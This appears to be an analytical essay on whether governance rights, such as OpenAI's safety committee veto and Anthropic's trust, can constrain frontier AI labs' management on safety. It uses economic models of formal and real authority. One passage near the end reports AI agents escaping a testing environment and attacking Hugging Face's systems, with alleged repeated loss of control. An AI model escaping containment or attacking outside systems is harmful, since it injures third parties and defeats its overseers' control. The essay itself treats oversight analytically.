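# Whether governance rights over frontier AI labs' safety decisions can be made effective against management

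## What governance rights over AI safety decisions are and who holds them

A governance right over a company is a legal power, held by someone other than its managers, to influence or examine the company's decisions. Some holders can block a decision outright, while others can only see the documents behind it or replace the people who will make the next one. At frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, these rights matter most for safety decisions, which are about whether and how to train, test, use internally or release a model given the harm it could do. Boards of directors, a charitable foundation, a trust, regulators and state attorneys general each hold such rights over at least one of these companies.

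The best-known arrangements are at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both companies departed from the ordinary corporate form largely over safety, according to McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*. The theory was that developers who look only to profit will make unsafe choices whenever those are more profitable. It is much less clear whether the arrangements work as intended. Management (the chief executive and other executives who run the company day to day, including founders in executive posts) usually knows more than its overseers and has its own view of what is safe. A right adds little if it works only when management agrees with its holder. It is harder to establish when a right changes what a company does over its managers' objections.

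### The corporate law in outline

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors, which sets its priorities and appoints and can dismiss its senior executives (officers) (jeanne-s, 2026). A shareholder who opposes a planned release ordinarily cannot forbid it, and has to help elect directors who will forbid it or replace the chief executive. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes a partial exception in start-ups, where venture capital firms bargain for board seats and often for vetoes over certain major steps.

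Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and to put the company's interests ahead of their own. In an ordinary company under the law of Delaware, where most large American corporations are incorporated, loyalty to the company means serving the shareholders' financial interest, so directors are expected to favour profit when it conflicts directly with safety. Courts rarely enforce this expectation strictly, because under the business judgment rule they do not second-guess decisions that directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a personal conflict. McDonnell and Rozenshtein observe that this leaves safety-minded managers significant leeway. The rule gives equal protection to a board that approves a risky release.

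A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. It may earn a surplus but has to spend it on its purpose, and its directors typically choose their own successors. A nonprofit can also control a business. Foundations own many companies in Denmark, and the studies that McDonnell and Rozenshtein review generally find that these companies perform about as well financially as others, often with somewhat less risk. The form's weakness is accountability, because no shareholder can vote the directors out or sue them.

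The attorney general, the chief legal officer of a US state, is responsible for filling part of that gap. California's attorney general is primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets, as the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI states. State attorneys general came to negotiate over AI safety through this role. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later put its business into a for-profit subsidiary. When it restructured that subsidiary in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan, and OpenAI made a series of commitments to them (the restructuring agreements) before they agreed not to object.

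The recast subsidiary, OpenAI Group PBC, is a public benefit corporation (PBC), as is Anthropic. Directors of a PBC must balance shareholders' interests, a stated public benefit, and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. They may not ignore the public benefit, but they need not put it first, and only shareholders with a sizeable holding can sue over the balance they strike. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think the form does little by itself, since a company can treat the public as a pretext and pursue profit as before. OpenAI's agreement with California replaces this balancing with a stricter rule for safety and security issues. On these, the PBC's directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests.

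A duty of this kind governs how directors should reason, but it gives nobody outside the boardroom a say. Outsiders get a say only through specific rights.

### Five kinds of right

The most direct governance right is the right to approve or block a decision, because its holder can stop the decision without having to persuade or replace anyone. For example, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC), can require safety measures up to and including halting a model's release.

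A right to appoint and remove directors gives its holder only indirect influence over safety decisions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports from the company's prospectus. Trustees who wanted to stop a release would have to find directors who shared their view, and those directors would then have to overrule or replace management. This may be an adequate way to shape a company over years, but it is slow when a release is due next week.

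Rights to be informed and to inspect do not by themselves let their holders decide anything. California's attorney general, for instance, can meet senior members of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) every quarter, or more often as needed, and receive timely information about its operations. Rights over a company's governing rules are used less often but can undo all the others, because whoever can amend the charter can remove a veto or a power of appointment. OpenAI's agreement with California guards against this by requiring the PBC to get the OpenAI Foundation's written approval before changing its mission or corporate governance guidelines.

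The last right is the right to sue, which the other rights depend on when management refuses to comply. The same agreement sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and both parties, the attorney general and the nonprofit, accepted that court's jurisdiction in advance. A member of the public who thought that OpenAI had broken its word is not a party to the agreement.

### When a right is effective

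A right is effective if it changes the decision when its holder, properly informed, would want a change and management opposes one. This definition doesn't depend on how often the holder uses the right. A holder with an effective right can still make harmful mistakes. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn, for example, that nonprofits could be overly cautious and slow down very beneficial innovations.

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Monday. One test result would lead a safety committee to hold the model back, but the chief executive wants to go ahead. The committee can stop the release only if six conditions are met.

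The committee's legal power must cover this decision. A veto over public releases does not cover a model that is still in training or that the company only uses internally. The members must be secure, because management or its allies could otherwise remove the veto by dismissing them or rewriting their powers. They must know about the test result, which in practice means that someone has told them or that they can look for themselves. They must also be independent enough to want something that the chief executive does not. Without this requirement, a committee of the chief executive's friends would trivially satisfy the definition, because it would never want a change that management opposes.

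The holders of a right must also be able to withstand the consequences of using it. OpenAI's board had undisputed power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, but when it did so in November 2023, nearly 670 of some 700 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back in the post within five days. Finally, if the company releases the model despite the committee's refusal, a court or a regulator must be able to enforce that refusal soon enough to make a difference.

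Strength in one of these conditions does not make up for serious weakness in another. An unqualified veto is useless to a committee that never hears of the test, and full information is of little use to a committee that expects the company to collapse if it acts. Some gaps can be filled from outside, as when an employee passes on information that management withheld, but a right that depends on such luck is weak.

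Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is a hard case for the definition. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei attributes the delay to a higher standard of alignment (making a model behave as people intend) and security than the company could then meet, and says that no incident prompted it. He puts American companies rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a real concession. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, Amodei was also ready to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

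This safety decision appears costly, but it is not evidence of an effective right, because management made it. The announcement does not indicate what would have happened if Amodei had wanted to start in November and the trustees or directors had wanted to wait. The company's position had also changed within weeks, and management could reverse it again. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi had concluded that Anthropic would not slow its development alone and wanted most such measures to bind the whole industry. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, made a similar complaint about Anthropic's earlier and smaller slowdown, telling Fortune (2026) that the field needs predictable and verifiable pacing rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

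The trust may still have influenced the decision. An executive who knows that outsiders choose most of the board may propose only what that board would accept, so no conflict becomes visible. This is an example of the second hard case, a right that nobody uses. An outside observer can't tell whether such a right is useless or so credible that management never tests it, just as a lender's power to call in a loan keeps a borrower careful.

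Even when a body exercises a governance right, it can remain unclear whether the right is effective against management. Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. In the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he testified that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring. Management may have agreed because it knew the committee could insist, or because it did not much mind waiting. Only the first would show that the right was effective, and the testimony does not settle which it was.

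Deterrence depends on the same six conditions, though. A chief executive has no reason to fear a veto if its holders will not learn of the problem, will not dare to act on it, or will be gone before they can. So where there is no record of open conflict, it makes sense to check the conditions one at a time. If several plainly fail, deterrence is unlikely to explain the lack of conflict, but if all of them hold, an unused right deserves some credit as a deterrent.

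### Who holds what at five companies

At OpenAI, only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them, although it owns only about 26% of the company (Whitehead, *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*). The Foundation's committee has authority over releases. The two attorneys general have rights to information and notice. Delaware's, for example, is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

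Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026 with five classes of common stock, only one of which the public could buy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trust holds a single share that elects the board's majority. A company of the seven co-founders holds another single share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and all the ordinary shares together carry the rest (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). One of the founders is the chief executive, and another, Daniela Amodei, is the president and chairs the board. Anthropic thus has an outside holder of governance rights, but management has a large part in the founders' block of votes. thezvi reads the structure as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

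As far as their public arrangements show, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no comparable outside holder of governance rights. Apart from regulators' powers, safety decisions rest with management and with boards that answer to shareholders. Founders hold shares with extra votes at all three companies.

DeepMind's leaders negotiated for a more independent structure with Google, which had owned the London laboratory since 2014. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the talks. The options included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. Alphabet, Google's parent company, called off the talks in late April 2021, and an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead. The laboratory's leaders were asking an owner to give up control it already had, and they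 had no legal means of making it do so. With mostly Google executives as members, the board hardly meets the condition of independence as a check on Google.

DeepMind has since become even less separate from Google. In August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, named no successor. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and answers to Pichai. DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing independence. Google disputed that power was moving to California and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

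Nolan's account also shows what happens when employees have views on safety but no governance rights. Google's published AI principles included a commitment not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google deleted that commitment in February 2025, which it could do because the principles were its own policy. After Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, more than 580 employees signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider. Staff in London then began a union drive. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through a conciliation service.

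Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and holds a majority of its votes. Nasdaq rules therefore class Meta as a "controlled company", which does not need a majority of independent directors. Meta has kept an independent majority anyway (Dastin, Kerber and Wang, 2026, *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control*). Independence here means having no ties to the company. It gives directors no mandate over safety, and Zuckerberg has the votes to replace any director who uses it to oppose him.

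Musk's position is stronger still at xAI, which makes the Grok models and has been part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Musk controls roughly 85% of SpaceX's votes, according to Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company*. Even when a founder has that many votes, the board normally keeps the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, and the founder is protected by being able to replace the board. Under the terms in SpaceX's stock market listing filing, only holders of the class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chair, and Musk owns about 94% of those shares. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) reports that the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called the provision uncommon. Shareholders would also face obstacles to suing. Texas, the company's legal home, allows it to bar suits by holders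 of less than 3% of the stock, and an arbitration clause keeps investors from joining in a class action.

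## Why a legal right to decide may not give control

A committee that can halt a model's release, as OpenAI's can, may still approve almost everything managers propose if it relies on them for information about the model. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) modelled this situation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, and attribute the gap between the two to differences in information. Their first example is a board of directors and its management.

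### Who decides when the manager knows more

In the model, a principal (here, the holder of a governance right) has the right to decide, and an agent (the manager) looks for projects to propose. The projects look alike at first, and at least one would be very bad for each party, so neither wants to choose blindly. Both therefore investigate. The holder has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the manager has probability e. Either can raise that probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more work than the last.

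If the holder of the legal right learns the facts, the holder picks the project it likes best, whatever the manager recommends. If only the manager learns them, the manager recommends the project that suits management, and the holder accepts it for fear of picking something worse. If neither learns them, no project goes ahead. The manager has real authority only in the second case, which has probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the holder learns the facts and e is the probability that the manager does.

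Suppose that a part-time committee has a 20% chance of being informed (E = 0.2) and full-time managers have a 90% chance (e = 0.9). The committee decides in 20% of cases and the managers decide in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. In the remaining 8%, nobody is informed. The committee could lawfully reverse any of the managers' choices, but it doesn't because it knows of no better option.

These shares do not show how often the two sides disagree. Aghion and Tirole measure this by congruence, which in their simplest case is the probability that the same project is best for both. If congruence is 0.7, then in 27 cases out of 100 the manager has found a project that suits management and that a fully informed holder would want to change. The holder learns enough to overrule the manager in about 5 of these and approves the other 22. An effective right would change the decision in all 27, so this one works about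 one time in five. An observer would see a few refusals and could not tell which approvals a fully informed holder would have changed.

In the basic model, the holder defers to management on the assumption that even a project that suits only management leaves the holder no worse off than doing nothing. This assumption fits safety decisions badly, because a dangerous release could leave the holder much worse off. Aghion and Tirole note that an uninformed holder who faces such a project can still withhold consent until the manager shows that the proposal is not the harmful one. This works only if the manager can provide what they call hard information, meaning evidence that the holder can verify, and if nothing happens without consent. If a company releases its models unless somebody objects, it will also release them in the 8% of cases that nobody understands.

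### What closer oversight costs

The obvious remedy is for the holder to investigate more, but this changes the manager's behaviour. A manager who finds a good project benefits fully only if the holder does not step in and choose another. The manager therefore keeps investigating until

(1 − E)b = g′(e),

where b is the manager's benefit from the preferred project and g′(e) is the cost of slightly more effort. At E = 0.2 the left side is 0.8b. At E = 0.6 it falls to 0.4b, so the manager's reward for extra effort has halved and the manager makes less of it. The holder now controls more of the decisions but has fewer good proposals to choose from. Aghion and Tirole even find that the best-designed firm gives its superiors more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise. Overload makes it believable that they will not interfere, as a mere promise would not.

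At an AI company, initiative might mean running a test that nobody ordered or developing a new safeguard. A committee that reconsidered every technical choice could discourage both. Managers would also have less reason to tell the committee what they know.

Aghion and Tirole acknowledge a limit to this argument. When both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement, closer checking simply improves behaviour. Many safety duties are like this. If a company's safety framework, its written policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards, requires a certain test before release, checking that staff ran it does not discourage useful initiative. The loss of initiative is a reason for restraint on open questions, such as which of several safeguards to build, but not a good reason to skip checking compliance with a fixed rule.

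Time pressure also moves real authority to management. In another extension of the model, the holder can investigate a proposal only after receiving it, and every month of investigation is a month without the product. If the holder does not discount the future, it approves the proposal unread whenever

a/(1 − a) ≥ hT.

Here a is the value the holder expects from an unexamined proposal, as a share of the best possible value, h is the rate at which the holder would begin to learn the truth, and T is the time until the product is obsolete. If a = 0.8 and h = 0.5 a month, the left side is 4. For a product with a life of six months, the right side is 3, so the holder approves at once. For a product with a life of twelve months, it is 6, so the holder examines the proposal first. Frontier models have short commercial lives, so the pressure to approve without examination is probably strong. But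 the formula counts only the benefits lost through delay, and a committee worried about serious harm has good reason to take longer.

### When an informed holder still gives way

Knowing the facts may not be enough. Aghion and Tirole also consider a manager who can start a project without approval and a holder who can stop it afterwards at a cost. Such a holder steps in only when the loss from letting the project continue exceeds that cost. A slightly fuller rule brings in the other things that a holder of a veto has to weigh. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The holder blocks a release if

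s(pL − d) > c.

In this rule, p is the holder's estimate of the chance of serious harm, L is the size of the loss from that harm, and d is the loss from delay, including the benefits users miss. s is the chance that the decision stands, and c is the loss from the conflict, which is outside the brackets because the holder bears it even if the block fails.

Suppose a loss of L = 100 has probability p = 0.1, the cost of delay is d = 5, s = 1 and c = 3. The expected loss is 10, and subtracting the cost of delay leaves 5. This is greater than c, so the holder blocks. Changing any one of three terms can reverse the decision.

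| Change | s(pL − d) | c | Holder's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | Blocks |
| p falls to 0.04 | −1 | 3 | Gives way |
| s falls to 0.4 | 2 | 3 | Gives way |
| c rises to 6 | 5 | 6 | Gives way |

Managers can change all three terms without changing the legal right. They can lower p by choosing which results to pass on and how to describe them. They can lower s if they can replace the holders or get around the refusal. They can raise c if employees, investors or business partners are ready to leave, as OpenAI's directors discovered in November 2023.

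Management's influence on the holder's estimate of p is the hardest to detect. A holder who gives way because s is low or c is high still knows that the release is too risky, and may resign or complain. A holder who believes that p is 0.04 expects a loss of 4 from the release and a cost of 5 from delay, and would approve the release even if blocking it were free and certain to succeed. That decision is reasonable if 0.04 is an honest estimate.

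Management may be able to stop the holder from blocking by making small changes to several terms at once. If only one term changes from its original value, to p = 0.09, s = 0.8 or c = 3.5, the holder still blocks. If all three change together, the left side is 0.8 × (9 − 5) = 3.2, which is less than 3.5, and the holder gives way.

Some of the terms also depend on people outside the company. L should count only the harm that a block would prevent, which may be small if a competitor is about to release a similar model. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, doubt that OpenAI's present directors will hold the company back in the near future, partly because rivals have caught up with it or even passed it. They add that engineers could take an abandoned project to another firm or start their own. The block would still hold at OpenAI, but it would prevent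 little harm.

### Amoral drift

The blocking rule treats the holder's aims and the surrounding pressures as fixed, but both can change over the years. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) use the term "amoral drift" to describe how markets push a company with social aims towards profit. In their original account, this happens through a takeover. In one of their examples, a company can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of damage. The clean choice is better for society, and shareholders who care enough about the damage would vote for it.

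Suppose a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the whole company and announces that anyone who refuses will later have to sell at a price equivalent to $110. Each small shareholder reasons that a few shares will not decide the outcome, so refusing would lose money and prevent no damage. They all sell, and the company becomes dirty even though most of them would have voted against it. Nobody has a matching incentive to buy a dirty company and clean it up, because the buyer would have to pay $150 for a business that would then earn $100.

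Hart and Zingales think this drift may be less serious than it once was, since American law and common takeover defences now make such offers difficult and usually force a vote. They believe some pressure remains because directors and fund managers wrongly think they have a duty to maximise share value. The takeover mechanism hardly applies to OpenAI or Anthropic, where buying ordinary shares would not give a hostile bidder control of the board. One defence Hart and Zingales suggest to founders is a board of like-minded people who choose their own successors. They warn that such a board works better in charities than in companies, where it also protects incompetent managers.

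The law professor Roberto Tallarita nevertheless applied the idea to AI companies in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). According to the article, as quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), a "waterproof solution" to amoral drift may exist, but nobody has designed one yet. In this version, the pressure comes from the need for capital. Tallarita argues in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024) that AI companies need enormous sums, and that investors are unlikely to provide them without asking for control rights in return.

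*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders but gave large financial stakes to two groups with more leverage, employees who receive shares and technology companies that supply computing power. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, want profit as shareholders do, but they can also cripple the company by leaving. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, so its staff had a great deal to lose. Altman had also told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Under the blocking rule, superstakeholders raise c and lower s.

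Tallarita also argues that even if investors had no leverage, somebody would have to hold the board to its mission. A contract can forbid particular transactions, but it cannot specify which chief executive to hire or when to dismiss one. Directors must therefore keep wide discretion, and outsiders cannot easily judge their character. Tallarita considers state attorneys general too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits, so he proposes giving outsiders both the power and a strong incentive to enforce the mission. Even so, he regards corporate governance as a help during a transition, after which governments must control catastrophic risks themselves.

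The pressures are real, but there is little evidence of a steady drift. Both accounts rely heavily on a single boardroom dispute at OpenAI, and the Harvard Law Review chapter acknowledges that its account of what happened there is speculative. A company may also relax a safety policy because its view of the risk has changed.

Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company, is a partial counterexample. When the multinational Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board on which a majority of independent directors chose their own successors and oversaw the brand's social mission. These directors were still independent after two decades under a profit-seeking owner. In July 2021 they decided, over Unilever's objections, not to renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. They were willing to bear the conflict, but their decision did not last, because in 2022 Unilever gave the distributor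 everything it needed to go on selling the ice cream indefinitely. Fried and Reiter treat the episode as a warning that such guardians may do too much rather than too little, because Unilever's investors suffered and the directors did not get what they wanted either. (Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes that their article covers.)

### Several holders, uncertain stakes and repeated dealings

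The calculations so far assume one holder, stakes that an investigator can discover, and a single decision. Adding a second holder may make it more or less likely that someone learns the facts. If two overseers each learn them independently with probability 0.2, there is a 36% chance that at least one does. But if each relies on the other and investigates less, so that its own probability falls to 0.1, the chance is 19%, slightly worse than with one attentive overseer. Aghion and Tirole find that either can happen, depending on how steeply the burden of investigating rises. They also note that overseers with different aims are more likely to block a project if each has a veto, whereas a manager may be able to play them off against each other if they decide collectively. At OpenAI, anything the attorneys general learn would usually have to reach the committee to stop a release.

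The assumption of known stakes is more troublesome. An investigator in Aghion and Tirole's model learns either everything or nothing, but safety tests are seldom that conclusive, and two well-informed people can disagree about p after seeing the same result. This matters most for rare catastrophes. If the original p = 0.1 and L = 100 are replaced with p = 0.01 and L = 1,000, the expected loss is still 10 and the holder still blocks, but it would stop blocking if p fell to 0.008. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely, so management could get its way without hiding anything, by making a respectable argument for a slightly lower figure. A holder can protect itself by establishing beforehand that doubt counts against release.

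Assuming a single decision, by contrast, makes governance rights look weaker than they are. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who deals with many subordinates in turn and builds a reputation for overruling them only in important matters. This superior may choose to intervene rarely, whereas one who rubber-stamps proposals doesn't know enough to do otherwise. Repeated decisions can also make a veto worth using when it would not be worth using once. With c = 6 in the blocking rule, the holder loses 1 by blocking today's release, but gains overall if the block makes management's later proposals safer by more than 1 in total. Managers who understand this will change a release before they submit it, so the holder never has to use the veto.

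A threat to block risky releases is still weaker when the holder lacks the information to detect them. Suppose managers gain G if a risky release gets through and lose K if the holder blocks it. If the holder would find the problem and block the release only 20% of the time, the threat deters managers only when 0.2K > 0.8G, which means K must be more than four times G. If the holder would catch half of such releases, K need only exceed G.

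At Ben & Jerry's, a right may also have worked without being used. In 2008 the company's chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The independent directors say they objected that the closure would violate the company's social mission, and that Unilever agreed to keep the plant open. Their account comes from a complaint they later filed against Unilever, and Unilever may have had other reasons for keeping the plant open. Still, Fried and Reiter report that the two sides kept their conflicts out of public view for about twenty years, although the directors at times considered suing.

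Any respect the directors had earned over the plant did not protect them in 2021, when the dispute led to counter-boycotts and divestment by several American states. A party gives way to protect future dealings only if it values them more than the decision at hand. Managers who believe that one model will decide the race with their competitors therefore have little reason to give way. They can also build a reputation for resisting blocks, since a holder whose last block failed will expect a lower s next time.

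## The power to block a model's release

The exact form of a rights holder's legal power to block a release affects how much management gains by keeping quiet. The fullest public example is the power held by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which had four members in late 2025. The main public source on that power is the memorandum OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 as part of its restructuring.

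### What the California memorandum provides

Under paragraph 8, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, including when they respond to the committee's decisions. If the committee halts a release, the PBC's board may not resist on the ground that the delay will cost investors money.

It may still resist by arguing that the delay is bad for humanity. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that the safer future is one in which many people share power over AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe. A director who believes this could sincerely conclude that the mission favours release. In the blocking rule, paragraph 8 excludes lost profit from d, the loss from delay, but still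 counts the benefits that users miss. It also applies only to directors, although executives and researchers make many safety decisions that never reach the board.

Paragraph 9 preserves the powers that the board of the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, gave the committee in a written resolution of September 15, 2024. These include "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and the companies it controls in developing and deploying models. The PBC and the nonprofit must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice" over the PBC's safety and security actions. "Effective" here probably means "in practice" and doesn't guarantee that the right would work if management opposed it. The attorney general receives the contract and any material amendments. OpenAI has published neither the contract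 nor the resolution.

Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may observe every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives whatever safety and security information the board receives. The paragraph does not require management to give him a test result that it withholds from the board.

Paragraph 11 adds that the committee can order mitigation measures, including a halt to a release, even if the model is within the risk thresholds. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, relies on such thresholds, so without this wording management could answer a halt by pointing out that the model had met the framework's requirements. The wording could have mattered when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and the company concluded in *Path to Astra*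 (2026) that its safeguards were sufficient for release under the framework. The committee could have accepted that conclusion and still held the model back. OpenAI had last updated the framework in April 2025, and Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that it did not yet reflect what the attorneys general had negotiated.

Delaware's attorney general secured very similar terms. The Delaware News summary includes the mission-only rule, the chair's observation rights and the power to halt a release that the thresholds would allow. It omits the contractual approval right, which wrongly suggests that the committee has only a veto. The omission probably doesn't matter legally, because Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) traces the approval right to both Delaware's formal statement and California's memorandum.

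### Approval, veto and advice

OpenAI's board formed the committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member, to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). In September 2024, Altman left the committee and it gained the authority to delay launches. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, described this as a growth in its powers. The language of approval appears in the memorandum a year later.

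Advice, a veto and a right of approval differ most in what happens when the committee is silent.

| Design | Committee is silent | Committee objects | Management withholds a bad test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Release goes ahead | Release may go ahead anyway | Management avoids an awkward recommendation |
| Veto | Release goes ahead | Release stops | Committee may see no reason to act, so release goes ahead |
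| Approval | Release waits | Release waits | Committee can decline to approve, so release waits |

Suppose management has ten models ready for release and knows that three failed a test for dangerous capabilities, but reports only the seven passes. If the committee has only a veto and uses it only when it knows of a problem, it will block none of the models unless it discovers the failures itself. With a 20% chance of discovering each failure, it will miss an average of 2.4 of the three. If the committee instead has a right of approval, and approves no model without seeing its result on this test, the seven models that passed are released and the other three wait. The committee can also infer that a missing result is probably a failure, since management would gladly hand over a pass, so hiding a failure gains management nothing.

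The power to block a model's release only works if the committee knows which test results to expect. If management runs twelve tests and submits only the nine with good results, someone on the committee has to notice that three are missing. The committee also has to be willing to withhold approval until it receives them, because approving every file that arrives would reduce its power to a formality. However, safe models also have to wait until the committee has time to review them, so a part-time committee could become a bottleneck.

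A committee with a veto could get much of the benefit of a right of approval by announcing that it will block any model whose results it has not seen. But it would still have to learn of each release in time to block it, and it would have to start the conflict itself, whereas a committee with a right of approval can wait for management to act. A contract can just as easily turn a right of approval into a veto with a deadline, by treating silence as consent after a certain number of days.

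It is unclear which kind of power OpenAI's committee has. Paragraph 7 of the memorandum clearly requires the PBC to get the nonprofit's "prior written approval" for six listed kinds of action, such as amending its mission or selling material assets, so the PBC may not take those actions if the nonprofit doesn't respond. The approval right in paragraph 9 doesn't include the words "prior" and "written" or list the actions it covers, and its meaning depends partly on what "current practice" was.

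In a September 2024 announcement, quoted by Peters in The Verge, OpenAI said its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major model releases. The committee and the full board would oversee launches together, with "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". This reads like a veto over major releases, shared with a board that included Altman. Practice may have changed by October 2025. Kolter later spoke of a "final review" of models, which sounds more like a step that a release has to pass. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) credits the committee with "final authority" over releases. The published wording supports a power to stop releases, but only the contract could show whether each one needs the committee's consent first.

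### What counts as safety and security

Even a strong right of approval applies only to decisions within its scope. If management treats a decision as commercial or as routine research, it will not ask for approval, and the decision will again go ahead if the committee says nothing. The scope depends largely on the phrase "safety and security", which the memorandum does not define.

Kolter interprets the committee's remit broadly. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), he said the committee's concerns went well beyond existential risks, to "the entire swath of safety and security issues" that widely used AI systems raise. The article's examples range from weapons of mass destruction to a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health. But Kolter's interpretation does not bind management, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has never publicly described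 its own. Several of OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are borderline cases under the remit's wording.

Internal use of unreleased models is the most urgent of these. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harm occurred during testing, without any release. California sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC over the attack in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models, and that it admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

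The committee's oversight power expressly includes model development, and the approval right refers back to that description. Both therefore probably cover how OpenAI tests its models and uses them internally. The committee's power to halt these activities is less certain, because the only halt paragraph 11 mentions is to a release. An order to stop an experiment would have to count as some other mitigation measure. That is a natural reading, but management could dispute it while the experiment continued.

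OpenAI has since added an alignment check that a model like Astra must pass before internal use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). This is the right kind of barrier at the right stage. But OpenAI's description does not mention the committee, so it is unclear whether management alone can decide that a model has passed.

The pace of training is harder to classify. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted one of them on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Ending such a pause is plainly a safety decision, so the approval right should cover it. An ordinary decision to train a larger model sooner may add as much risk, but management could call it research planning, and the memorandum provides no test for telling the two apart. A committee would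 end up running the company's research if it claimed authority over every such decision, but without any authority over them it would see models only after OpenAI had built them.

In February 2026 OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose whether the committee reviewed it. The committee oversees deployment practices, and supplying a model to a military customer is arguably deployment. But if the model is already on sale, there is no release to halt, and management could treat the contract as an ordinary sale. The case for requiring committee approval would be strongest if a contract changed a model's safeguards or permitted uses that the public version refuses. It would be weaker if the objection were to military work as such, which many people would consider an ethical question rather than a safety one.

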